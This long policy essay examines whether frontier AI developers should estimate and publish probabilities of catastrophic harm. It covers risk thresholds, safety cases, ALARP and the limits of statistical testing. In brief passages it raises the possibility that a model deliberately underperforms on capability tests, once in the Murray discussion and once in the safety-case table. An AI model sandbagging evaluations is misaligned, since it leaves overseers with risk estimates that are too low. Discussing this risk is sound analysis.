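Both methods are meant to show where an estimate is weakest. In the running example, the developer has no good evidence for how often the model's help leads to a billion-dollar attack. With ten cases of help a year, changing that figure from one in ten to one in 100,000 changes the forecast from one attack a year to one in 10,000 years. The developer would learn more by studying what stops attackers after they get help than by testing the model another 10,000 times. Because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together, halving any one of them halves the risk, so the developer can look for the one that is easiest to halve.

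Dividing a risk into steps can also make an estimate worse. Murray and colleagues accept that a specialist may answer a broad question well from experience, such as whether a government's hackers would get into a network. When the question is split up, the specialist may overlook some of the ways in. Experts may also picture different attacks, so that their combined answers describe an attack that could never happen. Murray and colleagues therefore stop dividing a step when they think further division would add more error than it removes.

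The steps may also be linked, like the pipe break and the cooling failure in the nuclear example. In the workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues note that an AI model good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, yet most current risk models treat such abilities as independent. Suppose the chance of success at each of two steps is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If the two chances are unrelated, the average chance of passing both steps is 25%. If the same ability determines both, the average is 41%. A risk model with ten such quantities has 45 pairs to check for links.

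Some omissions are harder to see. Analysts can add a "leak" term for routes to harm that they haven't listed, much like Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. They also assume that tests show a model's full abilities. If testers failed to draw them out, or the model deliberately underperformed, the estimates for every scenario would be too low. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility would outweigh any other source of uncertainty if they included it.

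The workshop paper responds that rough models can still support the same decision. Two models may give very different totals for yearly damage but rank the same safeguard first. That helps a developer choose safeguards, but it doesn't help a regulator enforce a limit on the total.

### Comparing companies and years

If one company puts the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack at one in a thousand and another at one in a hundred, a regulator can ask why they differ, which it could hardly do if both had written "low". Numbers also allow comparison with better-studied risks in other industries.

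However, the difference may come from the method. A company that models three scenarios tends to report a lower total than one that models thirty, even if their products are equally dangerous. The workshop paper acknowledges that estimates from differently structured models are hard to compare and that there is no objective test of how many scenarios are enough. It suggests building models from shared parts, such as those in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques. No equivalent exists for biological weapons or loss of control.

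Touzet and colleagues also warn that people give too much weight to numbers, especially precise ones. A company's estimates are easier to compare from year to year if it keeps the same method. To compare companies, a regulator would probably have to prescribe a common method, which the EU's Code of Practice does not do.

### Who decides what is acceptable

When a company calls a risk "acceptable", it may mean that the chance is tiny, or that the chance is substantial but worth taking. Specialists are well placed to judge how large the chance is, but they have no special authority to decide whether it is worth taking. In the cyber paper, Jackson and colleagues call that decision a societal question, not a statistical one. Most people exposed to AI-enabled cyberattacks never agreed to the risk and can do little to change it. Touzet and colleagues likewise leave the tolerable level of risk to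 democratic deliberation.

A calculation can also hide value judgments about which scenarios to model and which harms to count. Many people who could argue about "no significant additional risk" would struggle to challenge a Monte Carlo simulation.

Advocates would rely on independent experts to examine these choices. Participants in the workshop wanted outside evaluators to be able to challenge a developer's model, and they objected to one organisation both advising and auditing a developer. They also wanted only trusted bodies to have access to details that might help an attacker. The public would still need to see at least the final estimate and its main assumptions, so a rule that let companies keep their estimates private would not be enough.

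### Estimating before there is much data

Engineers made the first large-scale estimates of the probability of reactor accidents in 1975, when they had little experience of serious ones. Jackson, Raman and colleagues also point to Bayesian networks for ship collisions, for accidents that spread through chemical plants, and for ecological damage where no field data existed.

The workshop paper itself points out a weakness in the comparison with reactors. Nuclear engineers could specify most of the ways a plant might fail, but no comparable list exists for a general-purpose AI model. Advocates reply that an early estimate is useful even if inaccurate, because making one shows which assumptions are in doubt and what data to collect. Touzet and colleagues do not claim that numerical methods are more accurate than verbal ones.

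But this reply also suggests a weaker rule. Murray and colleagues say that setting out the steps from a model's abilities to real harm is valuable even before anyone adds numbers. A regulator could require developers to set out these steps and identify the weakest evidence, without asking for a probability. Advocates answer that without estimates, the regulator can't tell which danger is greatest or whether the total risk is tolerable. SaferAI's method can't yet fully establish whether the total risk is tolerable either, because Murray and colleagues had to limit the range of scenarios to make each one detailed enough to estimate.

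Advocates of probability estimates would also keep some other kinds of rules. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for failures that must not happen. They want the same for AI, but they think current models are too opaque for anyone to give firm guarantees against the worst harms.

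## The case that the numbers would be false precision

Critics of mandatory estimates think a published chance of catastrophe would look like a measurement but would be a guess. Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make the best-known version of this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Other critics study safety in aviation, nuclear power and defence, and some support numerical targets in those fields.

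Critics make four objections to estimating the probability of catastrophe, which are often treated as one. They say that the estimate has no foundation, that it hides value judgments, that a developer can produce whatever figure it needs, and that working on it takes effort away from safeguards. Any one of these could be true even if the others were false. They also have different consequences for a disclosure rule, which makes a developer reveal its estimate, and a permission rule, which allows a release only if the estimate is low enough.

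### What a probability could rest on

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster has three ways to convince a sceptic. One is a reference class, a set of similar past events. A car insurer, for example, looks at the accidents of similar drivers. Another is a tested theory. Astronomers understand the physics of asteroid impacts and have observed thousands of small ones, so they can work out how often a much larger one should occur. A forecaster with neither can only offer a personal judgment and point to a good record on other questions.

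They argue that AI catastrophe has none of the three. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes, but none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Theory doesn't show this either. Some researchers estimate how much computation human-level AI will need by comparing it with the brain, but this relies on a shaky assumption and doesn't address whether people would lose control of the AI.

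Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters to show why a good record doesn't prove that someone's estimates of rare risks are accurate. Both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster had the better score under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. They conclude that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare risks.

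That conclusion is too strong. In the calculation, the two forecasters answer different questions, mostly about ordinary events on which both would be right. Suppose instead that both answer the same thousand questions, all about events whose true chances are spread evenly between zero and 1%. The cautious forecaster would expect at least ten of the events to happen, but only about five would. A thousand questions would therefore usually show that the cautious forecaster's estimates are too high. But they would not distinguish a forecaster who says "one in a million" from one who says "one in 100,000", and skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over to AI.

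The essay also addresses a narrower problem than the one regulators face. It criticizes governments that would restrict AI because of a forecast of human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They don't object to companies making forecasts for their own use, and they want anyone who publishes a forecast to explain its method and evidence, which a disclosure rule could require.

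They repeated the argument in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, and added that the effects of each policy are as uncertain as the risk. Restricting powerful AI to a few organizations might prevent a catastrophe or make one worse, so a government could not choose a policy from the probability of catastrophe alone, even if that probability were reliable.

### Events that nobody has described

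The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his co-authors raise a more basic difficulty in *Dark Speculation*. In the standard mathematics, an analyst assigns probabilities to events that someone can describe, and can add them up only if the events do not overlap. Suppose an analyst gives a 2% chance to a billion-dollar attack on a power grid and a 3% chance to a billion-dollar attack by a criminal gang. The chance of at least one of these events could be anywhere from 3% to 5%, because a gang might attack the grid.

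Drug regulators can usually avoid this problem. Doctors know what liver damage looks like and how to test for it, so the regulator only has to find out how often a new drug causes it. Medicine needed more than a century to develop the shared vocabulary and reporting systems this requires. Carpenter and his co-authors argue that frontier AI has no comparable list of harms, and that nobody has yet thought of some of the harms that belong on one.

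This objection is serious against totals that analysts build up from scenarios, but weaker against a single, broadly defined event. Either an AI-enabled cyberattack will cause more than $1 billion in damage next year or it won't, and those two outcomes cover every route to the attack, including unknown ones. Someone can give that event a probability, as people do for a horse race. But the figure is a bare judgment, without the separate steps that advocates wanted outsiders to check. Carpenter and his co-authors do not reject numbers, since they want insurance underwriters to put probabilities on detailed scenarios.

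Andrew Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, offers a way to sort these cases. He asks separately how well people understand the possible outcomes and how well they understand the likelihoods. The examples here apply his four categories to cyberattacks:

| | Outcomes are clear | Outcomes are disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Likelihoods are clear** | Risk: how often a type of server breaks down | Ambiguity: whether lost business counts as damage from an attack that has already happened |
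| **Likelihoods are unclear** | Uncertainty: how often a model's help leads to a billion-dollar attack | Ignorance: a kind of attack that nobody has thought of |

Stirling thinks calculated probabilities suit only the "risk" category, and that experts tend to treat the other three as risk too. Kaplan and Garrick would use degrees of belief for "uncertainty" as well, but their approach is weaker on ambiguity, because more evidence about an attack will not settle whether lost business should count.

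### Why the figures hold for aircraft

Engineers in other industries also estimate the chances of accidents they have never seen, and airliners crash about as rarely as the engineers predict. Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that this success is weak evidence that such predictions would be accurate for other technologies.

An aircraft maker can't test a part for a billion hours, which is more than 114,000 years. Engineers therefore test parts to a lower standard and multiply their failure probabilities. If each of two independent parts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. This figure depends on the parts being independent and the tests resembling real flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, tests engines by firing dead birds into them from a cannon. Specialists still argue about the type, number and speed of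 the birds, and a real flock can hit two engines at once. Small errors in these assumptions do little harm in most engineering, but they can invalidate a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

Downer thinks the figures for airliners are accurate because regulators really depend on the record of earlier airliners rather than on the tests. New airliners closely resemble old ones, which have flown long enough for their reliability to be known, and manufacturers learn from each accident. Concorde departed from the usual design and had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, which Downer considers roughly ten times worse than the record of ordinary airliners. One crash is weak evidence for a rate, but even without it, Concorde would have flown far too little to confirm a one-in-a-billion figure.

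Nuclear reactors also have too little operating history to demonstrate the reliability that the US regulator requires. About 400 reactors, with widely varying designs, were operating in 2011. Even if all of them had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, their combined hours would have been about ten times too few. Downer cites estimates of one serious meltdown in every 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years, a far higher rate than official assessments had predicted.

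The same comparison came up at the AI Action Summit in 2025, where the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute brought together people from AI companies, the EU's AI Office and the nuclear and aviation industries. Under the heading "Beware the analogy", the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* lists the participants' reasons for doubting that AI could adopt similar numerical targets. Frontier models are new and constantly changing, there are few past incidents to learn from, and people use the models for almost anything. Some participants disagreed because the nuclear industry was still new when it began to discuss thresholds.

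The dissenters are right that an industry can set a numerical target early, but it may not be able to tell whether a system meets that target. Downer's figures suggest that the nuclear industry could not do so even decades later. AI developers may gather experience faster, since millions of people can use a model within weeks. But most of that experience concerns everyday failures, and developers soon replace the model with a different one.

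An unfounded number is a reason to reject a disclosure rule only if it would mislead people more than inform them, even with its range and reasoning attached. This could happen with the general public. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* cites an investment strategist who told CNBC that the odds of AI destroying humanity by mid-century were 50/50, which many viewers would take for a finding. It is less likely with a regulator's staff, who can read the assumptions. A permission rule requires a much better estimate, because it gives no clear answer when the honest range includes values both above and below the limit, as it probably would in the running example.

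### Putting a figure on ignorance

Some researchers reply that an estimate doesn't have to be a single number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) recommends methods that separate chance from ignorance. He imagines a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. A reasonable estimate of the probability of rolling a star is 1/3, the share of the seen sides that have one. But the evidence guarantees only one star among the six sides, so the "Belief" in a star is 1/6. As many as four sides could have stars, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between the two comes from the three unseen sides and would disappear if someone looked at them.

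Lohn suggests asking experts for three figures that add up to 100%: how certain they are that a catastrophe will happen, how certain they are that it won't, and how much they don't know. One expert might answer 25%, 75% and 0%, and another 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%. Both answers correspond to a probability of 25%, because in each case a quarter of the expert's evidence supports a catastrophe. But a policymaker who saw only "25%" wouldn't know that the second expert has almost no evidence.

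Reporting both Belief and Plausibility answers much of the complaint about false precision, although nobody can measure ignorance precisely either. But it makes a permission rule harder to write. Suppose the limit is 5% and a developer reports a Belief of 1% and a Plausibility of 40%. If the rule applies to Belief, the model passes, and a developer who runs fewer tests will find less evidence of danger and pass more easily. If the rule applies to Plausibility, developers have a good reason to test, but hardly any new model might pass.

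### Value judgments inside the number

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object mainly to who decides how much risk is acceptable. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who thought that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risk. They argue that AI companies now also decide how much risk everyone else must bear.

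Starr also showed how a total can conceal a moral choice. Many people think it worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to be disabled for a day each, but the two count equally in an estimate of expected days of disability. Participants in the OECD discussion similarly worried that people's respect for numbers can hide how much a risk threshold depends on values.

Khlaaf and Myers West criticise AI companies for making safety claims without numbers, and hold up the "safety integrity levels" of conventional engineering as the standard to follow. At the strictest level, a protective system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. They insist that such figures apply to a particular system in a particular use, just as aviation regulators certify a specific aircraft rather than vehicles in general. On this view, a permission rule would be reasonable if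 the public set the limit and the developer specified the use. That would work for a model that helps to run a power station, but it is harder to apply to the running example, where the danger comes from people using a general-purpose model in ways its developer never intended.

The value judgments hidden in a number are a good reason to reject a disclosure rule only if they stay hidden after disclosure, for instance because a developer may keep its choice of scenarios and harms secret. A legislature can require developers to publish those choices, and a company that writes "acceptable risk" conceals at least as much as one that gives a number. For a permission rule, the legislature would have to decide which harms count and where to set the limit. If people can't agree on which harms count, a problem Stirling calls ambiguity, a single limit would only impose one side's answer.

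### Figures produced to order

In the STEPS Centre's *Politics in the language of uncertainty*, Stirling points out that risk calculations can give very different answers under different assumptions, so interested parties have a strong incentive to choose those that produce the number they want. The online essay *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* warns against "regulation asking for fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments".

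The running example shows how easy this could be. Suppose the limit is one billion-dollar attack in 1,000 years, and the model gives sufficient help ten times a year. If one case of help in 1,000 leads to such an attack, the developer should expect one attack in 100 years and cannot release the model. If the figure is one in 10,000, the model just meets the limit. A regulator would have no evidence to contradict the lower figure.

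Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, suspect that forecasters overestimate the danger, partly because people who already fear AI are drawn to forecasting it. A common scoring rule also encourages overestimates, since it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a zero chance to something that then happens. A company seeking permission to release a product has an incentive to understate the danger. No standard correction would fix both biases, so a regulator has to know who produced a figure and what they stood to gain.

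Under a disclosure rule, a convenient figure does serious damage only if outsiders can't spot the assumptions behind it and trust the developer more because of it. It does serious damage under a permission rule whenever the evidence supports estimates both above and below the limit and the developer chooses the assumptions. Independent estimators would take that choice away from the developer, but the evidence would still support estimates on both sides of the limit.

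### Effort taken from safeguards

A low probability estimate can also lead people to stop preparing. A 1957 study for the US government examined the effects a major reactor accident would have. According to Downer, such studies ended after a 1975 study calculated that these accidents were too improbable to consider. Evacuation plans came to focus on small leaks, and operators continued to build several reactors on one site, where an accident at one can endanger the rest. At the time of the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the US regulator's fallout models reached only 50 miles.

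The calculation may not have been the real cause. Downer also reports that many people at the time believed open discussion of possible disasters would make nuclear power politically impossible. Officials who wanted to avoid that discussion might have found another reason without the low figure, though it did give them a respectable one.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan propose that governments instead invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Examples include AI-assisted security testing for schools and hospitals, and better screening of orders for synthetic biology materials. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

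The direct cost of making estimates is a weak objection to a disclosure rule, because a company that trains frontier models can afford even a method as slow as SaferAI's. Complacency is a better objection, but it applies only if officials relax their other demands when they see a low figure. A permission rule makes this more likely, because officials can end their inquiry once the figure is below the limit. A legislature could guard against this by requiring safeguards and emergency plans regardless of the estimate.

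### Deciding without a number

A regulator or developer that refuses to estimate a risk still has to judge it. Narayanan and Kapoor make such judgments themselves. They observe that governments must set priorities and do not worry much about alien invasions, presumably because an invasion seems very unlikely. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader replied under their 2024 essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse.

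Their answer is that governments should choose policies that help across a wide range of possible risks, even if the risk turns out to be negligible. This works well for hospital security, which is worth improving in any case, but not for the decision to release a particular model. Neither releasing the model nor blocking it is right across the whole range, because releasing it is a mistake if a billion-dollar attack is likely, and blocking it deprives people of a useful product for nothing if the chance is negligible.

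A regulator could instead decide in advance which side must prove its case when the evidence is inconclusive. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Britain's HSE assumes a credible bad scenario, which puts the burden on those who create the risk. In the running example, the first approach would allow the release, and the second would require the developer to show what would keep the damage below $1 billion.

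## The case for numbers that guide but do not decide

Some researchers take a position between the advocates of required risk estimates and their critics. They want someone to state an acceptable level of risk and estimate the actual level, but they would not let the comparison alone decide whether a company releases a model.

The fullest version of this case is in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The OECD's later account of the summit discussion has the same title. Koessler and colleagues advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

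### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

As in the scheme behind SaferAI's grades, the company first decides how much risk it will accept. It then maps how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and finds the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed that limit without further safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold. Testers then only have to check whether a new model has reached the threshold, which is easier than estimating the risk afresh.

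The meaning of a risk threshold depends on whether it covers one hazard or several. American rules for rocket launches once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: flying debris, toxic release and blast. In 2016 the rules replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same total. An AI company that accepted a 1% yearly chance of disaster from each of ten independent kinds of attack would accept a yearly chance of nearly 10% overall.

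Other industries do not share a figure that AI could copy. For an accident from transporting hazardous substances that kills 1,000 people, British authorities treat a yearly chance above one in 10,000 as unacceptable. For an accident that kills as many people at fixed installations and in tunnels, a Swiss limit is one in a billion. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally choose the figure for AI, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company developing it.

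They want a risk threshold mainly because it concerns harm directly. Scores on hacking and biology tests have no common unit, so a company that sets its capability thresholds without estimating risk may tolerate far more danger in one field than in the other. It may also set them too strictly if it considers only whether an ability could cause a disaster and not how likely that is. Ziosi and colleagues add that safeguards are harder to justify when nobody has linked them to a specific way harm could occur. Fixing the acceptable risk in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide later that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

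The main argument against relying on risk thresholds is that the estimates are poor, partly because neither companies nor governments know enough to make good ones alone. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about attackers and about weak points in a country's defences.

A fixed threshold also gives a company a reason to lower its risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps, such as acquiring a biological weapon and releasing it, instead of asking everyone about the overall risk. This would make it harder for the company to manipulate the overall estimate, though less so if the company picks the assessors.

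### What it means to inform a decision

Under this proposal, a company that exceeded a risk threshold might have to run more tests, or tell its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release. The threshold would work more like a goal than a limit. US nuclear regulators use their numerical safety goals in a similar way, to help decide which requirements to impose on plants in general.

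Koessler and colleagues leave companies a good deal of freedom. A company might keep a capability threshold that it estimates allows too much risk, because the capability is very useful or because the company has good reason to distrust the estimate.

They would give the numbers more weight if estimates became more reliable, and they recommend collecting records of near misses and small-scale harm to help improve them. They don't say how reliable the estimates must be or who would judge, so a company that wanted to keep its discretion could keep saying they weren't ready. A regulator could prevent this by setting a test in advance, such as requiring independent teams' estimates for the same model to fall within a factor of ten of each other. Wide disagreement would show that the estimates weren't ready to decide anything, though agreement wouldn't prove them right, since the teams might share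 a mistake.

### Safety cases without an overall probability

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to reach a decision when nobody can calculate the total risk. All three people who wrote the risk threshold paper also co-wrote this one. The developer starts by assuming the system is unsafe and has to argue otherwise. To do so, the developer states a claim and the conditions under which it applies, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. A reviewer then looks for defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine the argument if justified.

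The main claim can contain a probability. In one sketch, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a chance of at least one in ten million a year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. But they expect early safety cases to use verbal claims or capability thresholds. In the running example, the developer might claim that offering the model through its own website for one year poses no unacceptable risk of a billion-dollar cyberattack:

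| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Users can't easily get enough help for such an attack | 10,000 failed attempts by testers | There is a kind of request that nobody tried |
| The tests showed the model's full abilities | Further tests with its refusals removed | The model underperformed on purpose |
| Staff would notice an attacker and close the account in time | Exercises in which employees pose as attackers | Attackers spread their work over many accounts |

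If the reviewer thinks the testers may well have missed a kind of request, the developer can bring in testers with different backgrounds, or restrict access until it has a better answer. Neither step requires anyone to multiply probabilities. If someone later finds a way around the safeguards, the developer can see which claim has failed and what depended on it. Making the model freely available to download would need a new safety case, because the developer could no longer close anyone's account.

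The reviewer still has to decide how much doubt to tolerate, since no developer can rule out every reason a safety case might be wrong. If the safety case relies on a capability threshold, the developer must also explain why a model below that threshold is safe enough, which again requires a judgement about risk. Buhl and colleagues expect safety cases to move towards direct measures of risk as methods improve.

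Buhl and colleagues also expected the simplest argument, that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, to stop working as models advanced. For cyberattacks, this may already be happening. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. No model released before 2026 had completed it. Of two models released in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten. A developer of such a model has to argue instead that its safeguards will hold, and Buhl and colleagues found no well-established methods for supporting such an argument.

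### Objections from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, support safety cases for AI but think that AI researchers use the term without adopting enough of the method. In their view, most published examples rely on testing a finished model for dangerous behaviour. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as bird strikes are only one part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues want an AI developer's safety case to begin before training, for example with decisions about which dangerous material to remove from the training data, and to continue until the model is retired.

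They also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case merely approves a decision already made. They found that one template for AI cyber risk cited evidence for its claim of no risk from new kinds of cyberattack, but gave no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. In the running example, the missing argument would be the one that connects "all 10,000 attempts failed" to "attackers will fail too".

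The criticism applies more to the published templates than to the original proposal, since Buhl and colleagues also wanted developers to start the safety case during development and update it after release. But it matters if safety cases are meant to replace an overall probability, because a regulator without that number depends on the quality of the argument, and the table above covers only the last stage of the model's development.

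### ALARP when the harm has no limit

Feakins and colleagues also consider a release with a tiny chance of causing human extinction, a harm whose severity, they write, "would appear to be infinite". They suggest that ALARP helps here because it spares a developer grossly disproportionate costs. But they don't work through the comparison between cost and harm. If the harm is infinite, it seems that no finite cost of reducing the risk would be grossly disproportionate, so ALARP would require the developer to bear any such cost.

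ALARP works well enough for a billion-dollar cyberattack. A safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of the attack from 2% to 1% saves an expected $10 million a year, so a developer could reasonably refuse one that cost $1 billion a year. If the harm is infinite, however, cutting its probability by even one in a trillion is worth an infinite amount, so no cost is disproportionate and the developer could never stop adding safeguards. It could also never release the model if cancelling the release would reduce the risk further. And if cancelling also carried some chance of extinction, perhaps because a more careless company would take the developer's place, the expected harm would be infinite either way, and the developer could not use ALARP to choose between them.

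A very large but finite value avoids the infinities. If society would spend $10 million to prevent one death, eight billion deaths would count as a loss of $80 quadrillion. A safeguard that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion would then be worth $80 million, and one that lowered it by one in a trillion only $80,000. The developer would have to tell these two cases apart, which nobody can do with present methods. ALARP therefore depends more on the probability estimate when the harms are most severe. A regulator could instead require every feasible safeguard short of cancelling the release, but it would then be judging, without a number, that the remaining risk of extinction was small enough.

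### Acting on a risk that nobody can quantify

Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, argues that governments do not need precise numbers before they regulate. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, he points out that governments already regulate in response to climate change, pandemics and genetic modification, even though they have had to guess at some of the risks. He also thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor's principle against limiting freedom because of disputed beliefs would invalidate much of existing law.

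For catastrophic risks he recommends "maximin", which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. In the running example, the worst result of releasing the model is a billion-dollar attack, while blocking it might at worst lose a product worth $50 million a year. Maximin therefore favours blocking the model, whatever the probability of the attack.

Taken literally, maximin would also block the model even if the chance of an attack were one in a trillion. Tokson avoids this by applying maximin only where the risk of catastrophe is "nontrivial", but someone then has to decide which risks are trivial. Maximin also assumes that the worst outcome of regulating is known to be milder than the worst outcome of not regulating, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute.

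Tokson also believes that rough estimates are possible. He would multiply the chances that someone builds an AI far more capable than people, that its goals conflict with ours, and that it then drives humanity to extinction. His precedents include machines that already beat people at chess, AI systems that pursued the wrong goal, and species that died out after more capable ones arrived. These make each step easier to imagine, but they don't establish whether its probability is 1% or 50%. The total is one in a million if each step has a 1% probability, and one in eight if each has 50%. His legal argument holds despite this uncertainty, because a government can decide that a danger deserves precautions without knowing where in that range it lies, but the argument doesn't establish how strict the precautions should be.

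### Whether the estimate has only moved

Capability thresholds have the same difficulty because, as Stelling and colleagues objected, a company that uses them still accepts some level of risk. Suppose a company requires stronger safeguards once its model gives enough help for a major cyberattack in more than one attempt out of 10,000. With a million attempts a year, a model just below the threshold would give that help about 100 times a year. The company doesn't know how often that help would lead to a billion-dollar attack. It has accepted one such attack every ten years if one case in 1,000 leads to one, or one every 10,000 years if the figure is one in a million. In OpenAI's framework, the graders found no explicit link between the capability thresholds and the company's own definition of severe harm.

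Making the judgment earlier lets a company consider the risk before it has a finished product that it wants to sell. Outsiders can also review one threshold more easily than a new estimate for every model. But the threshold can go out of date even if the model stays the same. If the number of attempts doubles, so does the expected number of attacks, with no change in the test results.

Anterola and colleagues tried to make the hidden judgment explicit. For cyberattacks, they used SaferAI's method of comparing expected damage with and without AI. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). They calculated that to keep the added harm from a model like Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would give them. This implies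 that a public release would add about $67 billion in harm a year.

They present these results as illustrations because they chose many of the inputs themselves. The $1 billion is a yearly total, which could consist of a thousand attacks costing $1 million each, whereas California's law concerns a single incident. They found too little evidence to propose any figure for biological weapons.

They propose a capability threshold for cyberattacks, with stronger safeguards once a model can complete the whole simulated attack at least some of the time. They say this threshold would stand even if the dollar figures changed. The figures help explain why the threshold matters, but they were not used to set it. Applying the threshold takes care, since a model that fails every attempt with one computing budget may succeed with a larger one.

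The middle position therefore still requires the estimate, which a company can easily hide. If the company keeps its risk threshold private and may overrule its own estimate, outsiders can't distinguish its approach from choosing capability thresholds by instinct. They could if the company had to publish the estimate and explain any decision to depart from it.

### What experts think thresholds should rest on

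In autumn 2024, the OECD, the University of Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI surveyed specialists on many of these questions (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). Of the 379 people invited from the OECD's network of AI experts and from leading research institutions, 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

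| Proposal | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Use risk thresholds to inform decisions about releasing a model | 1.22 |
| Base capability thresholds on models of how harm could occur | 1.05 |
| Express thresholds as numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Base capability thresholds on studies of how much AI helps people | 0.61 |
| Base capability thresholds on risk thresholds | 0.54 |
| Forbid release whenever a model exceeds a risk threshold | 0.00 |

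The ratings broadly support using numbers to inform a decision without settling it. Participants were less enthusiastic about deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, the step that Koessler and colleagues consider most important. Private-sector participants were slightly against it on average (−0.08), while everyone else averaged 0.70. An average of zero on the strict rule could mean indifference or opposing views that cancelled out. Nearly a third of participants neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical.

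The survey is weak evidence that the middle position is right. Jonas Schuett, its lead author, also co-wrote the paper by Koessler and colleagues. The survey had no question about whether thresholds were a good idea, and only about 116 people answered the later questions. In a separate public consultation with 45 participants, one objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability."

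The specialists shared that worry. They agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk were lacking (1.23) and agreed more strongly that companies might play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44). Their strongest disagreement, out of all 98 statements, was with the idea that AI companies alone should set the thresholds (−1.43).

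## Whether testing can establish very small probabilities

Testing would settle many disputes over estimates if it could show how often a system fails, and it can do this for common failures. For failures as rare as regulators want catastrophes to be, the tests would usually take centuries, and calculating the failure rate from the results relies on assumptions that do not hold for AI models.

### What a clean record proves

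If a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any failure rate that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the system fails no more than once in 100 uses. For 99% confidence the bound is 4.6/n, as in the tables for safety-critical software in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015). Drug-safety specialists use the 3/n rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

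"95% confidence" means that a failure rate above the bound would have produced at least one failure 95% of the time or more. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound, because that chance also depends on what the engineer knew before the test.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free hours needed (95% confidence) | Time for one unit |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
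| One in a million hours | 3 million | 340 years |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

Running 10,000 units at once would shorten the longest test to 34 years. A single failure in that time would raise the total test time required from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion.

### Why debugging records don't shorten the test

In 1993 two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, applied this reasoning to the software that flies aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They accept that software faults are systematic, but the inputs that trigger them arrive unpredictably, so a program in use still has a failure rate. Their target was one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, ten times stricter than one in a billion hours. A program that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Even with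 10,000 copies running, testers would wait about 114 years on average for the first failure.

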